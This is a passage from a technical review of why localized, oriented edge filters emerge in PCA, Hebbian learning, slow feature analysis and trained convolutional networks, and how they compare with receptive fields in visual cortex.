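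$$K(s,u) = \exp\!\left[-\frac{s^2+u^2}{2W^2}-\frac{(s-u)^2}{2L^2}\right] = \exp\!\left[-\frac{\alpha}{2}(s^2+u^2)+\gamma su\right]$$

with $\alpha = 1/W^2+1/L^2$ and $\gamma = 1/L^2$.

A wave no longer solves the equation, but a bump of the form $e^{-\beta s^2/2}$ might. Putting it into the integral and completing the square gives

$$\int K(s,u)\,e^{-\beta u^2/2}\,du = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\exp\!\left[-\left(\alpha-\frac{\gamma^2}{\alpha+\beta}\right)\frac{s^2}{2}\right]$$

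This has the same shape as the original bump if $\beta = \alpha-\gamma^2/(\alpha+\beta)$, which simplifies to $\beta=\sqrt{\alpha^2-\gamma^2}$. The same calculation works for the bump multiplied by suitable polynomials. With $t=\gamma/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is always less than one, the first three principal components are

$$\phi_0 = e^{-\beta s^2/2}, \qquad \phi_1 = s\,e^{-\beta s^2/2}, \qquad \phi_2 = (1-2\beta s^2)\,e^{-\beta s^2/2}$$

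and their variances are $\lambda_0$, $t\lambda_0$ and $t^2\lambda_0$. Mathematicians know these as Hermite functions. The second is positive on one side and negative on the other, like an edge, and the third has a positive middle between two negative flanks, like a bar. The edge is exactly the first derivative of a Gaussian, one of the shapes that Lindeberg uses to describe simple cells.

If $W$ and $L$ are equal, the bump's width, $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, is about three quarters of the window's. The edge has 27% of the bump's variance, and the bar has 7%. The localization comes from the window, since widening the window widens all the filters without limit, and without a window PCA produces waves again.

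Orientation is more interesting. If correlations are the same in all directions, the two-dimensional components are products of the one-dimensional ones. The bump, $\phi_0(x)\phi_0(y)$, is round. Next come two edges with exactly equal variance, one along each axis, and because they tie, any mixture of the two is an equally good principal component:

$$\cos\theta\,\phi_1(x)\phi_0(y)+\sin\theta\,\phi_0(x)\phi_1(y) = (x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)\,e^{-\beta(x^2+y^2)/2}$$

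This is an edge filter whose light-dark boundary has an angle set by $\theta$, which can take any value. The filter must have a preferred direction, although the window and the correlations have none. It has to be orthogonal to the bump, which is positive everywhere, so it needs both positive and negative weights. A disc with a ring around it would also meet this requirement, but its variance is lower by a further factor of $t$. The orthogonal pattern with the most variance has a single straight boundary, which gives the filter its direction.

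### Hebbian learning without photographs

In 1986, Ralph Linsker obtained oriented receptive fields this way by simulating a network with a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens a connection when the activity at its two ends is correlated. Each model cell had most of its connections near the centre of its field. MacKay and Miller, in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian rules*, explained the results using the two-dimensional version of the derivation above. Under such a rule, each principal component in a cell's weights grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its variance until the weights reach a fixed limit, so the fastest-growing component tends to dominate.

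For the covariances that Linsker used, MacKay and Miller calculated relative growth rates of 2.26 for the bump, 1.0 for the edge, and 0.41 for both the centre-surround pattern and a four-lobed one. The bump would therefore grow fastest, but Linsker's rule also added the same constant to every covariance. A strongly negative constant suppresses any pattern whose weights have a large sum. At the value Linsker used, the bump's rate drops to $-17.8$ and the centre-surround pattern's becomes 0.66. The edge's rate stays at 1.0 because its positive and negative halves cancel. The edge therefore outgrows the other patterns, unless another parameter of the rule makes the centre-surround pattern larger early in learning.

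MacKay and Miller found that the patterns are qualitatively the same if the connections have uniform density over a limited area, so the Gaussian falloff is a convenience. But they thought that negative connections, and the constraint on the final mix of positive and negative ones, might be biologically problematic.

Linsker's cells found one pattern each. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, gave a Hebbian rule that finds the principal components in order. If $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the list of weights of unit $i$ and $y_i$ is its output, each weight vector changes by

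$$\Delta\mathbf{c}_i = \eta\,y_i\Big(\mathbf{x}-\sum_{k\le i}y_k\,\mathbf{c}_k\Big)$$

The first unit learns the direction of greatest variance. Each later unit learns from what remains of the input after subtracting the part that earlier units represent, so it learns the next principal component. Sanger proved that the procedure converges from random starting weights.

Sanger modeled receptive fields by training a network on random noise instead of photographs. Each of the 2,000 training samples was a 64 by 64 image of Gaussian noise, blurred with a Gaussian of width 3 pixels and then multiplied by a Gaussian window of width 6. The network had 4,096 inputs and 16 outputs. Sanger compared cross-sections of three of the learned filters with published recordings. The first filter was qualitatively similar to the receptive fields of ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, and the third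 and sixth looked like those of simple cells in the cortex.

The derivation predicts this order. Blurring gives the noise a correlation length $L$ of about 4.2 pixels, so with $W=6$ the first component should be a bump about 4 pixels wide. The second and third should be edges, each with 38% of the bump's variance, and the fourth to sixth should be patterns, including bars, each with 15%.

The noise contains no edges or objects. Any weighted sum of its Gaussian pixels is also Gaussian, so the outputs of every filter in Sanger's network had no heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of zero. A filter can therefore look like a simple cell without responding sparsely to its training data. ICA could not have learned these filters from the same noise because it needs non-Gaussian inputs.

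In another experiment, Sanger trained a network on windowed 8 by 8 pixel blocks from a picture of randomly placed horizontal and vertical line segments. Its four filters were a blur, a horizontal edge, a vertical edge and a horizontal bar. Although this picture contained lines to detect, these filters were shaped much like those learned from noise. Sanger took this as evidence that filters for spatial frequency and filters for edges can look very similar.

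Sanger wrote that there was no evidence that the visual system develops by a mechanism like this. But the same paper argues that if the filters match real receptive fields, the cortex may be computing principal components, and would then share their optimal properties for reconstructing an input. Sanger drew this inference from shape to purpose using filters learned from blurred noise, and others later made the same inference for sparseness and independence.

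### Principal components of photographs

Two years later, Baddeley and Hancock applied Sanger's rule to real scenes in *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves* (1991). They trained 15 units on 120,000 windowed samples of 64 by 64 pixels from 40 images. The first filter was again a bump, followed by horizontal and vertical edges and then by higher-order patterns, two of which they called "bar-detectors". The orientation tuning of these two filters was similar to the tuning David Foster and Patrick Ward had inferred from experiments in which people detected briefly shown lines.

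Unlike the noise, the photographs had different statistics in different directions. Brightness stays correlated over longer distances horizontally than vertically, and even the bump was slightly wider than it was tall, with fitted widths of 9.8 and 9.1 pixels. Edges at different tilts would otherwise rank equally in PCA, so even a small asymmetry like this is enough to determine which comes first. When Baddeley and Hancock rotated the pictures by 45 degrees on the scanner, the filters rotated with them. So the statistics of photographs determine the orientations of the PCA filters, but the filters would have some orientation even without them.

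Hancock, Baddeley and Leslie Smith reported the work at greater length in a second paper. Davies and Eglen (2020), in *[Re] The principal components of natural images*, repeated that work with a random selection of the original photographs and reproduced all the main features. In the notes to their code, *Reproduction of Hancock, P. et al, 1991*, they explain that some of the later components came out in a different order, probably because their variances are nearly equal. They also repeated a test on images of printed text, in which one component responds to the gaps between words. That component appeared only when the spaces were large enough and the font was thick enough. So PCA does pick up structure peculiar to its input, but an edge filter among the first components is not an example of it.

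Many of the later filters do not look like receptive fields in the cortex. Some of Baddeley and Hancock's resemble cartwheels, with light and dark sectors alternating around a centre. Sanger also found that many of the 16 filters matched no known receptive field in the primate visual cortex.

The orthogonality requirement that produced the edge also limits PCA to two edge filters of this form at each place. If two such filters have tilts that differ by an angle $\delta$, their overlap is proportional to $\cos\delta$, which is zero only when they are at right angles. Later components must therefore be other patterns, such as cartwheels. V1, by contrast, has cells at many orientations for each part of the visual field.

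PCA with one window also does not produce a family of filters across positions and scales. All the filters have the same centre and, in the derivation, the same Gaussian envelope, and they become finer only by adding lobes. One could repeat the procedure with windows at many positions and of several sizes, but then the modeller would be choosing the positions and sizes that sparse coding learns from the data. Olshausen and Field's remark about earlier failures still holds for a full set of filters, but it does not support the idea that a single Gabor-like receptive field requires a sparse code.

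### Limiting the strength of connections

Filters can also become local without a window. Vincent and Baddeley (2003), in *Synaptic energy efficiency in retinal processing*, looked for receptive fields that transmit as much visual information as possible under a limit on total connection strength, which they treat as a measure of energy use.

Limiting a unit's total connection strength favours small filters over ones that draw weakly on many pixels. If a filter's squared weights add up to one, spreading the weight evenly over 100 pixels gives each connection a strength of 0.1, for a total of 10. Spreading it over 9 pixels gives each a strength of one third, for a total of 3. The limit makes the connections sparse, but the units' activity can be as dense as the input makes it.

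Vincent and Baddeley obtained centre-surround receptive fields like those of the retina, and accounted for how the fields vary with noise level and distance from the centre of gaze. Limiting the connections localized the fields, as the window did for PCA, but did not make them oriented, so they were not edge filters.

### Slow features

SFA starts from a different idea about what vision is for. The objects around us usually change slowly, while the light falling on a single receptor changes with every small eye movement. An output that changes slowly, even though its input changes fast, is therefore likely to reflect something about the objects. For an input $\mathbf{x}(t)$, SFA looks for functions $g_j$ whose outputs $y_j(t)=g_j(\mathbf{x}(t))$ have the smallest possible value of

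$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot{y}_j^{\,2}\rangle$$

where the dot is the rate of change and the brackets are an average over time. The outputs must also satisfy

$$\langle y_j\rangle = 0,\qquad \langle y_j^2\rangle = 1,\qquad \langle y_i y_j\rangle = 0 \;\text{ for } i<j$$

The zero mean is only for convenience. Unit variance rules out a constant output, which would be perfectly slow but useless. The last condition stops the units from all learning the same function. A unit also can't become slow by averaging over time, because $g_j$ depends only on the current input.

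For linear functions, $y=\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$, the solution comes from the equation

$$\langle\dot{\mathbf{x}}\dot{\mathbf{x}}^T\rangle\,\mathbf{w} = \lambda\,\langle\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^T\rangle\,\mathbf{w}$$

and $\lambda$ is the value of $\Delta$. This amounts to whitening the data, applying PCA to the changes from one moment to the next, and keeping the directions with the least variance.

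But linear functions are badly suited to moving images. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, therefore allowed every polynomial of degree two. To do this, one adds all products of pairs of inputs to the original inputs and solves the linear problem on the longer list.

Berkes and Wiskott made their image sequences from 36 photographs of natural subjects such as trees, animals and water. They moved a window across each photograph while rotating and zooming it, and rescaled the view to 16 by 16 pixels. Between frames, the window typically moved 3.56 pixels in each direction and turned about 7 degrees. Each run used 250,000 frames. Units received two successive frames at a time, or 512 pixel values, which PCA reduced to 100 numbers that kept 93% of the variance. Adding the squares and pairwise products of these numbers gives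 5,150 terms. PCA only saves computation here, and the window had no Gaussian weighting.

To see what the squared terms contribute, consider a wave with a wavelength of 8 pixels. If it moves by 3.56 pixels, its phase changes by 160 degrees, so the output $a$ of a linear filter tuned to it almost reverses from one frame to the next. Now add a second filter with output $b$, identical except for a quarter-cycle shift of its stripes. As the wave moves, $a$ follows a cosine and $b$ a sine, and

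$$a^2+b^2$$

stays the same, because $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$ for every phase $\varphi$. In a real scene this sum, the wave's energy, does vary, but only as the window moves between places with more or less contrast at that frequency and orientation. It is a slow signal, and a quadratic function of the pixels can compute it exactly.

The sum is also the standard model of a complex cell. Complex cells, the other main class of V1 neurons that Hubel and Wiesel described, respond to a bar or edge at a preferred orientation and keep responding when its position shifts slightly. Berkes and Wiskott found a good qualitative and quantitative match between their units and the complex cells in V1, including in properties that the standard model lacks. Some units preferred one direction of motion, some responded less when a bar was too long or a pattern had too many stripes, and in some the most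 inhibiting orientation was not at right angles to the preferred one.

The Gabor-like patterns in this work are pictures of the units' preferred stimuli. A quadratic unit has no single set of pixel weights to serve as its receptive field, so Berkes and Wiskott calculated the pair of frames that produces the largest response among all inputs of a fixed overall strength. The resulting picture can look just like an ICA filter even though the two units behave differently. Swapping light and dark changes the sign of a linear filter's response but leaves an energy unit's response, $a^2+b^2$, unchanged. The noise-averaging method used to map simple cells would therefore produce a blank map for an ideal energy unit, because each noise image and its negative evoke the same response and cancel in the average.

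The localization probably comes from the border of the patch. Suppose that a unit adds up the energy $e(p)$ at each position $p$ with a weight $m(p)$. If the scene shifts by $d$, the output changes by

$$\sum_p \big[m(p+d)-m(p)\big]\,e(p)$$

If the weights stop abruptly at the border, the output jumps whenever something with high contrast enters or leaves the patch. Weights that fade out gradually avoid these jumps. Rotation and zoom move the outer parts of the patch further than the middle, which again favours an envelope that is strongest near the centre.

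Slow feature analysis produces oriented filters only if its outputs are required to be uncorrelated. Energy summed over all orientations is as steady under shifts as energy at one orientation, and steadier under rotation, so slowness alone does not favor edges at a particular angle. But under this requirement, only one unit can encode the total. The others have to measure how the energy is divided among orientations and frequencies, which changes fairly slowly as long as the scene rotates by only a few degrees per frame.

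## Edge filters in networks trained on labels, including random labels

Sparse coding, ICA, PCA and slow feature analysis all learn from images alone, and each has had supporters who saw it as an account of what early vision is for. Edge filters also appear in networks trained only to produce the label supplied with each image. One early example is a small network from the 1980s that never saw a sharp edge during training.

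### A network that learned curvature from shading

In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe a network that estimates a surface's curvature from its shading. They generated 2,000 images of matte parabolic surfaces that differed in curvature, orientation, position and lighting direction. The input layer had 122 units with centre-surround receptive fields like those of the retina. These fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units that encoded the direction and size of the curvature and whether the surface was convex or concave. The network learned by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the output error. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

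Most of the hidden units had oriented receptive fields similar to those of simple cells, even though Sejnowski and Lehky had deliberately left sharp boundaries out of the training images so that shading was the only cue. Some of the oriented units mainly carried information about the direction of greatest curvature, and others about whether the surface was convex or concave. Since Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, researchers had generally assumed that cells with such fields detect the boundaries of objects. To find out which information a unit carried, Sejnowski and Lehky had to look at its connections to the output layer, which they called its "projective field". In the brain, researchers can only infer the projective field by studying the next stage of processing.

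When probed with bars of light, the output units also behaved like some complex cells. They responded to a bar of the preferred orientation anywhere in their receptive fields, and responded less if the bar was too long.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, concluded that it is difficult to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field alone. They were arguing against the label "edge detector", but the same objection applies to inferring a sparse code from an edge-shaped field. The network is also not evidence that V1 computes curvature. It had to output a direction, so oriented units are unsurprising, and its input covered only a small patch of surface. They offered curvature as an alternative interpretation and suggested testing it by recording how real cortical cells respond to curved, shaded surfaces.

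### AlexNet and its successors

Modern image classifiers learn from photographs on a much larger scale. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network now known as AlexNet to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes, as they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper). Its top-ranked class was wrong for 37.5% of test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of earlier systems. AlexNet has 60 million adjustable parameters, and its first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same small filters at every position.

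The summary *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs* describes a network whose training objective contains nothing about sparseness, independence or slowness. Its first layer still learned filters selective for orientation and spatial frequency, and others selective for colour. The network ran on two graphics processors, and the filters on one were largely insensitive to colour while those on the other were specific to it.

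In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Jason Yosinski and colleagues observed that first-layer filters of this kind appear across different data sets and training objectives. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) made the comparison with V1 more explicit in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*. They trained a classifier on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and placed a single 11 by 11 pixel filter before the usual first layer to model the relay station between eye and cortex. This filter developed a centre-surround pattern that had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard formula for centre-surround cells. Gabor functions approximated the 7 by 7 filters in the next layer.

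Convolution makes the filters in these networks local. The designers choose the filter size, so a filter can't spread over the whole image, much as the Gaussian window in Sanger's experiments confined the principal components. But the designers don't specify the pattern inside the filter. A natural explanation for the pattern is that edges at intermediate scales help in recognizing objects, since very fine detail is often noise and very smooth variation often comes from the lighting.

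### Does recognition need these filters?

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested that explanation. They first needed a way to compare whole sets of filters. Take the principal components $\mathbf{u}_i$ of the image patches that the filters see. For a set of $K$ filters $\mathbf{w}_k$, the energy profile is the list of numbers $e_i$ given by

$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbf{w}_k^T\mathbf{u}_i\big)^2$$

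Each $e_i$ measures how sensitive the filters as a group are to one principal component. Because the principal components of image patches are roughly waves, the profile also shows how sensitivity varies with spatial frequency. The similarity of two sets of filters is the correlation between their profiles.

Chowers and Weiss compared networks of two standard designs, VGG11 and ResNet18, on the object photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the faces of CelebA. They also trained VGG11 with random labels. In that case each image gets a class drawn by lot, and the network can do no better than memorize the list. Apart from the comparison with ResNet18, these average correlations are all for VGG11:

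| Data set | Different random starts | VGG11 and ResNet18 | Trained and untrained | True and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.18 | 0.96 |

Training moves the filters far from where they started and to nearly the same profile each time, with a peak at intermediate frequencies. Random labels lead to almost the same profile even though they define no objects to recognize, so usefulness for recognizing objects can't explain it.

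In a second test, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. With deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, this made almost no difference to the loss or accuracy on either the training images or new ones. Apparently the later layers can compensate for an untrained first layer, perhaps because the random filters lose little information. Many of these networks use filters that cover only 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and 64 random filters will normally preserve most of the information in 27 numbers. The result means that a classifier can do without learned filters in its first layer, so explaining why it learns them anyway requires looking at the training process.

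### How gradient descent produces the profile

Chowers and Weiss found such an explanation in a much simpler network. It has one layer of linear filters, and its output is the sum of their responses, averaged over all positions in the image. Training by gradient descent changes the average filter $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ at each step according to

$$\bar{\mathbf{w}}(t) = \bar{\mathbf{w}}(t-1) - \eta\,\big[A\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}(t-1) - \mathbf{b}\big]$$

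where $\eta$ is the step size, $A$ contains the correlations within the patches, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the average product of patch and label.

Along each principal component this becomes an equation for a single number. Let $\lambda_i^2$ be the variance of the patches along component $i$. If the labels have nothing to do with individual patches, the entries of $\mathbf{b}$ would be zero with unlimited data. In any finite data set there are small chance correlations, and these are larger along components that vary more. Their typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$. The filter's component then moves towards a resting value of $b_i/\lambda_i^2$, which is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, and it moves faster where $\lambda_i$ is large. Apart from a small contribution from the starting weights, the profile after $t$ steps is

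$$e_i \propto \frac{\big|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\big|}{\lambda_i}$$

For example, suppose three components have $\lambda$ equal to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, from smooth to fine, and the step size is 0.1. After 10 steps their sensitivities are about 0.65, 0.10 and 0.01, so the smoothest component dominates. After 1,000 steps they are about 1.0, 6.3 and 1.0, so the middle component dominates. In the limit they are 1, 10 and 100, which exactly offsets the differences in variance, so the filters whiten their input. On this account, the peak at intermediate frequencies is a stage on the way to whitening, and its position depends on when training stops.

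The formula contains no labels, which is why true and random labels can give the same profile. It assumes that labels are uncorrelated with small patches, and Chowers and Weiss found correlations near zero on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet. This makes sense because a few pixels contain very little information about whether the picture contains a cat. With the number of steps chosen to give the best fit, the formula's correlation with the profiles of real, nonlinear networks averaged 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. Its correlation with untrained filters was 0.1.

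To break the assumption, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy they had in one principal component, cut the list into ten equal classes and used these as the true labels. The correlation between the profiles from true and random labels then dropped to around zero. They also measured whitening directly, using the correlation between points 10 pixels apart. This correlation is above 0.5 in the original colour images, and random filters left it nearly unchanged. Learned filters reduced it to around 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

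### What the energy profile leaves out

It would be easy to read this as proof that random labels produce edge filters, but the energy profile can't establish that. Suppose we replace every filter in a set by a mixture of all of them, using a rotation to do the mixing:

$$\mathbf{w}'_k = \sum_j Q_{kj}\,\mathbf{w}_j, \qquad Q^TQ = I$$

The sum of squares in the definition of $e_i$ stays exactly the same, so the profile does too, even though the shapes of the individual filters can change completely. Chowers and Weiss include this invariance among the properties of their measure, and it's a sensible choice for comparing how much of each frequency two layers pass on.

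Bell and Sejnowski's PCA, ZCA and ICA filters all whiten the data, so the three sets differ only by a rotation and have identical energy profiles, but only the ICA filters look like V1 receptive fields.

In the simplified network, gradient descent changes all the filters by the same amount in the same direction, so if they start out small they end up nearly identical. Yet the formula derived from this network fits the profiles of real networks, whose filters visibly differ from one another. The formula explains which frequencies the first layer favours, but not why different filters respond to different positions and orientations.

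In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) had earlier used a symmetry argument to reach a related result. They assumed Gaussian inputs, random labels, and starting weights with no preferred direction. Under these assumptions, reversing the sign of every input along one principal component changes neither the statistics of the training data nor those of the starting weights, so the statistics of the trained weights must also stay the same. But the reversal would change the sign of any correlation between the weights along that component and along another, so that correlation must be zero. The covariance matrix of the trained filters therefore has the same principal components as the data. The rest of the matrix depends only on how strongly the filters weight each component. In their experiment with synthetic data, this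 weighting first rose with the component's variance and then fell.

Real images are not Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found approximate alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and real labels. For real labels, they give the same explanation as Chowers and Weiss, that small patches are nearly independent of the class. Alignment also helped later training in some settings, where a network first trained on random labels learned new images faster, even after Maennel and colleagues rescaled its weights to their original size.

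Maennel and colleagues collected the filters of 70 networks trained on random labels, each with 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and calculated the principal components of the whole collection. Many of these components visibly resembled the principal components of image patches. The researchers say the alignment was not obvious to the eye in individual filters. We would expect this, since a random mixture of waves can have the right covariance without looking like a wave or an edge. They also mention an earlier report that first-layer filters seem to acquire some useful structure from random labels, but "useful structure" could mean little more than alignment.

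### Localized filters without a built-in window

Both explanations rest on correlations between pairs of pixels, and the filters in a convolutional network are already small before training. A harder test is to connect every unit to every pixel and see whether the filters become local during training. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) report in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* that fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not develop local filters without special measures. But they found a simple task on artificial images for which local filters do develop.

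The network had 100 hidden units, and the images were 28 by 28 pixels. To make an image, Ingrosso and Goldt drew a smooth random pattern $z$ of correlated Gaussian values and passed each value through a function that levels off at both ends:

$$x_i = \frac{\operatorname{erf}\!\big(g z_i/\sqrt{2}\big)}{Z(g)}$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance of each pixel at one. If the gain $g$ is small, the function is nearly linear and the image is still a Gaussian blur. If $g$ is large, almost every pixel ends up near one of two values, and the image consists of light and dark blotches with sharp borders. In one class of images the correlations extended over 2.8 pixels and in the other over 5.6, and the network had to tell the two classes apart. Its objective contained no sparsity term.

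It learned to do so with more than 98% accuracy. About half of the hidden units, those that responded to the longer correlations, developed localized receptive fields, and the rest developed waves across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured localization with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

which is 1 if a unit has a single non-zero weight and $1/n$ if it has $n$ equal ones, so a field spread evenly over all 784 pixels would score about 0.001. The localized fields had different centres and together covered the input. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

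As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became localized. The network could therefore do the task fairly well using pairwise correlations alone, but localization required statistical structure beyond them.

They traced the difference to fourth-order statistics by studying a single unit. With $C_{ij}$ for the covariance of pixels $i$ and $j$, the relevant quantity is the fourth-order cumulant,

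$$\Delta T_{ijkl} = \langle x_i x_j x_k x_l\rangle - C_{ij}C_{kl} - C_{ik}C_{jl} - C_{il}C_{jk}$$

which extends excess kurtosis to sets of four pixels and vanishes for Gaussian data. If all four pixels are the same, it is the ordinary excess kurtosis. The equation for how the unit's weights change has one term that depends on the covariance and one that depends on $\Delta T$. With both terms, the receptive field became more localized as the gain increased. With only the covariance term, it did not become localized at any gain.

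This resembles ICA, and Ingrosso and Goldt draw the connection themselves, since training makes the distribution of the units' summed inputs less Gaussian. The familiar result in vision is a sparse response, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Here the tails became lighter, with the excess kurtosis of the summed inputs starting close to zero and turning negative as the receptive fields localized. Localized receptive fields therefore don't imply sparse responses, even when the data are strongly non-Gaussian.

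### Which inputs give localized fields

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out more exactly which inputs produce localization. They analysed a single neuron whose output is its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron has to output 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for images with short-range ones. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, then early in training, and for large images, the weights follow

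$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^T\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale. When pixels have variance one, each entry in the large brackets is the correlation between one pixel and the neuron's summed input. The function $\varphi$ acts on each of these correlations separately, and its form depends on the distribution of a single pixel's values. The last term mostly keeps the weights from growing without limit.

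For Gaussian pixels, $\varphi$ is a straight line, so doubling a pixel's correlation from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles its boost from 0.32 to 0.64. For pixels that are always $+1$ or $-1$, the same change raises the boost from 0.34 to 0.82, a factor of about 2.4. Regions where the weights are already strong then outgrow the others until a single bump remains.

Lufkin and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the sign of a pixel's excess kurtosis determines whether the learned fields are localized. A sufficiently negative value makes $\varphi$ curve upwards, which gives localized fields, and a sufficiently positive value makes it curve downwards, which gives waves or flat fields. The two-valued pixels have an excess kurtosis of $-2$, the lowest possible. In simulations with two families of artificial data, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly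 negative and close to 0 when it was positive, with very little variation between random starts. For two-valued data, the equation also correctly predicted the position of the field's peak in 26 of 28 runs.

A network of ten units followed the same pattern when its output weights were fixed. Its fields were sharply localized on data with a pixel kurtosis of $-0.93$ and looked like slow waves at $3.28$. When Lufkin and colleagues let the output weights learn as well, some units failed to localize even on data with a pixel kurtosis of $-1.17$. On data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where we would expect the neural network to learn waves, FastICA found localized filters because it searches for departures from a Gaussian distribution in either direction. The two methods therefore produce similar filters on some data sets and different filters on others, which we could not tell from their similar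 results on photographs.

The theory makes a more surprising prediction about elliptical distributions, whose surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. This family includes Gaussian distributions and some very heavy-tailed ones. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on the two covariance matrices, the neuron's weights can only settle into sinusoids on such data, however far from Gaussian the data may be. They checked the prediction on three elliptical distributions, including a Student's t distribution in 40 dimensions with tails so heavy that the neuron's summed input has infinite kurtosis. In all three cases, a sinusoid fitted the weights to within 10%.

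A likely reason is that whitening makes any elliptical distribution round, like the Gaussian cloud in which neither k-means nor ICA can find preferred directions. The responses of all filters then have the same distribution, so if one filter's responses are heavy-tailed, all of them are, including those of the wave filters. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the kurtosis of a unit's summed input is the wrong quantity for explaining localization.

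None of these fields is a Gabor filter, because, as Lufkin and colleagues point out, they have no preferred orientation or phase. They suggest that orientation might come from noise in the input, which an earlier efficient-coding model linked to it. It's also unclear whether photographs satisfy their condition, which requires negative excess kurtosis. Bell and Sejnowski's ZCA outputs are in effect whitened pixels, and their excess kurtosis was 4.5. Classifiers usually work on unwhitened pixels, which have a different distribution, and their task is not to compare correlation lengths. The small size of AlexNet's filters accounts for at least part of their localization, and Chowers and Weiss's formula accounts for much of the frequency tuning in classifiers like it. The orientation tuning of these classifiers still needs an explanation.

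## Why different learning rules arrive at the same filters

Sparse coding, independent component analysis (ICA) and some models of how synapses change all produce localized, oriented filters for the same reason. In *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (2016), Brito and Gerstner showed that these methods, whatever their stated purpose, change a unit's weights in essentially the same way. The shared rule favours filters that respond rarely but strongly, and on whitened photographs those filters are small oriented edges. However, the rule does not always produce edge filters, and several other methods produce them without using it.

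### Two curves and one function

Take a model neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$. It adds up its input $\mathbf{x}$ to get $u=\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$ and responds with $y=g(u)$, where the curve $g$ converts input current into a firing rate. A second curve, $h$, describes plasticity: each connection changes in proportion to its own input times $h(y)$. Brito and Gerstner put one curve inside the other:

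$$\Delta\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{x}\,h\big(g(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x})\big) = \mathbf{x}\,f(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}), \qquad f(u)=h(g(u))$$

The rule is ordinary Hebbian learning if $f$ is a straight line through zero and nonlinear Hebbian learning if $f$ is curved. Because only the combination of the neuron's response and its plasticity matters, a neuron with a curved response and linear plasticity can learn the same thing as a linear neuron with curved plasticity.

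Brito and Gerstner also worked out $f$ for a fairly realistic case. Their spiking neuron model is silent below a current of 0.08 nanoamperes (nA), and above that its firing rate rises by about 143 Hz per nA. Their plasticity model, which earlier researchers had fitted to visual cortex data, has $h(y)=y^2-by$ with $b=22.1$ Hz, so connections weaken when the neuron fires slower than 22.1 Hz and strengthen when it fires faster. The neuron reaches that rate at $0.08+22.1/143$, or about 0.23 nA. The combined function $f$ is therefore zero up to 0.08 nA, negative from there to 0.23 nA, and increasingly positive beyond.

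To see what such a rule achieves, let $F$ be the integral of $f$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\big\langle F(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x})\big\rangle = \big\langle x_i\,f(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x})\big\rangle$$

The right-hand side is the average weight change, so the weights move, on average, in the direction in which the average of $F$ rises fastest. Brito and Gerstner rescale $\mathbf{w}$ to length one after every step to stop it from growing forever. Learning then moves $\mathbf{w}$ towards a direction in the space of patches where the average of $F$ reaches a local maximum.

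Statisticians call this kind of search projection pursuit. They use it to find directions in which a cloud of data has an unusual distribution, usually one far from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) point out in *Independent Component Analysis* that projection pursuit assumes nothing about where the data came from. It finds the sources if the data are a mixture of independent sources, and otherwise it still finds the least Gaussian directions. It can therefore be used on photographs, which are only roughly mixtures of independent sources.

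### Sparse coding, ICA and BCM as cases of the rule

With a single unit of non-negative activity $y$, Olshausen and Field's objective becomes

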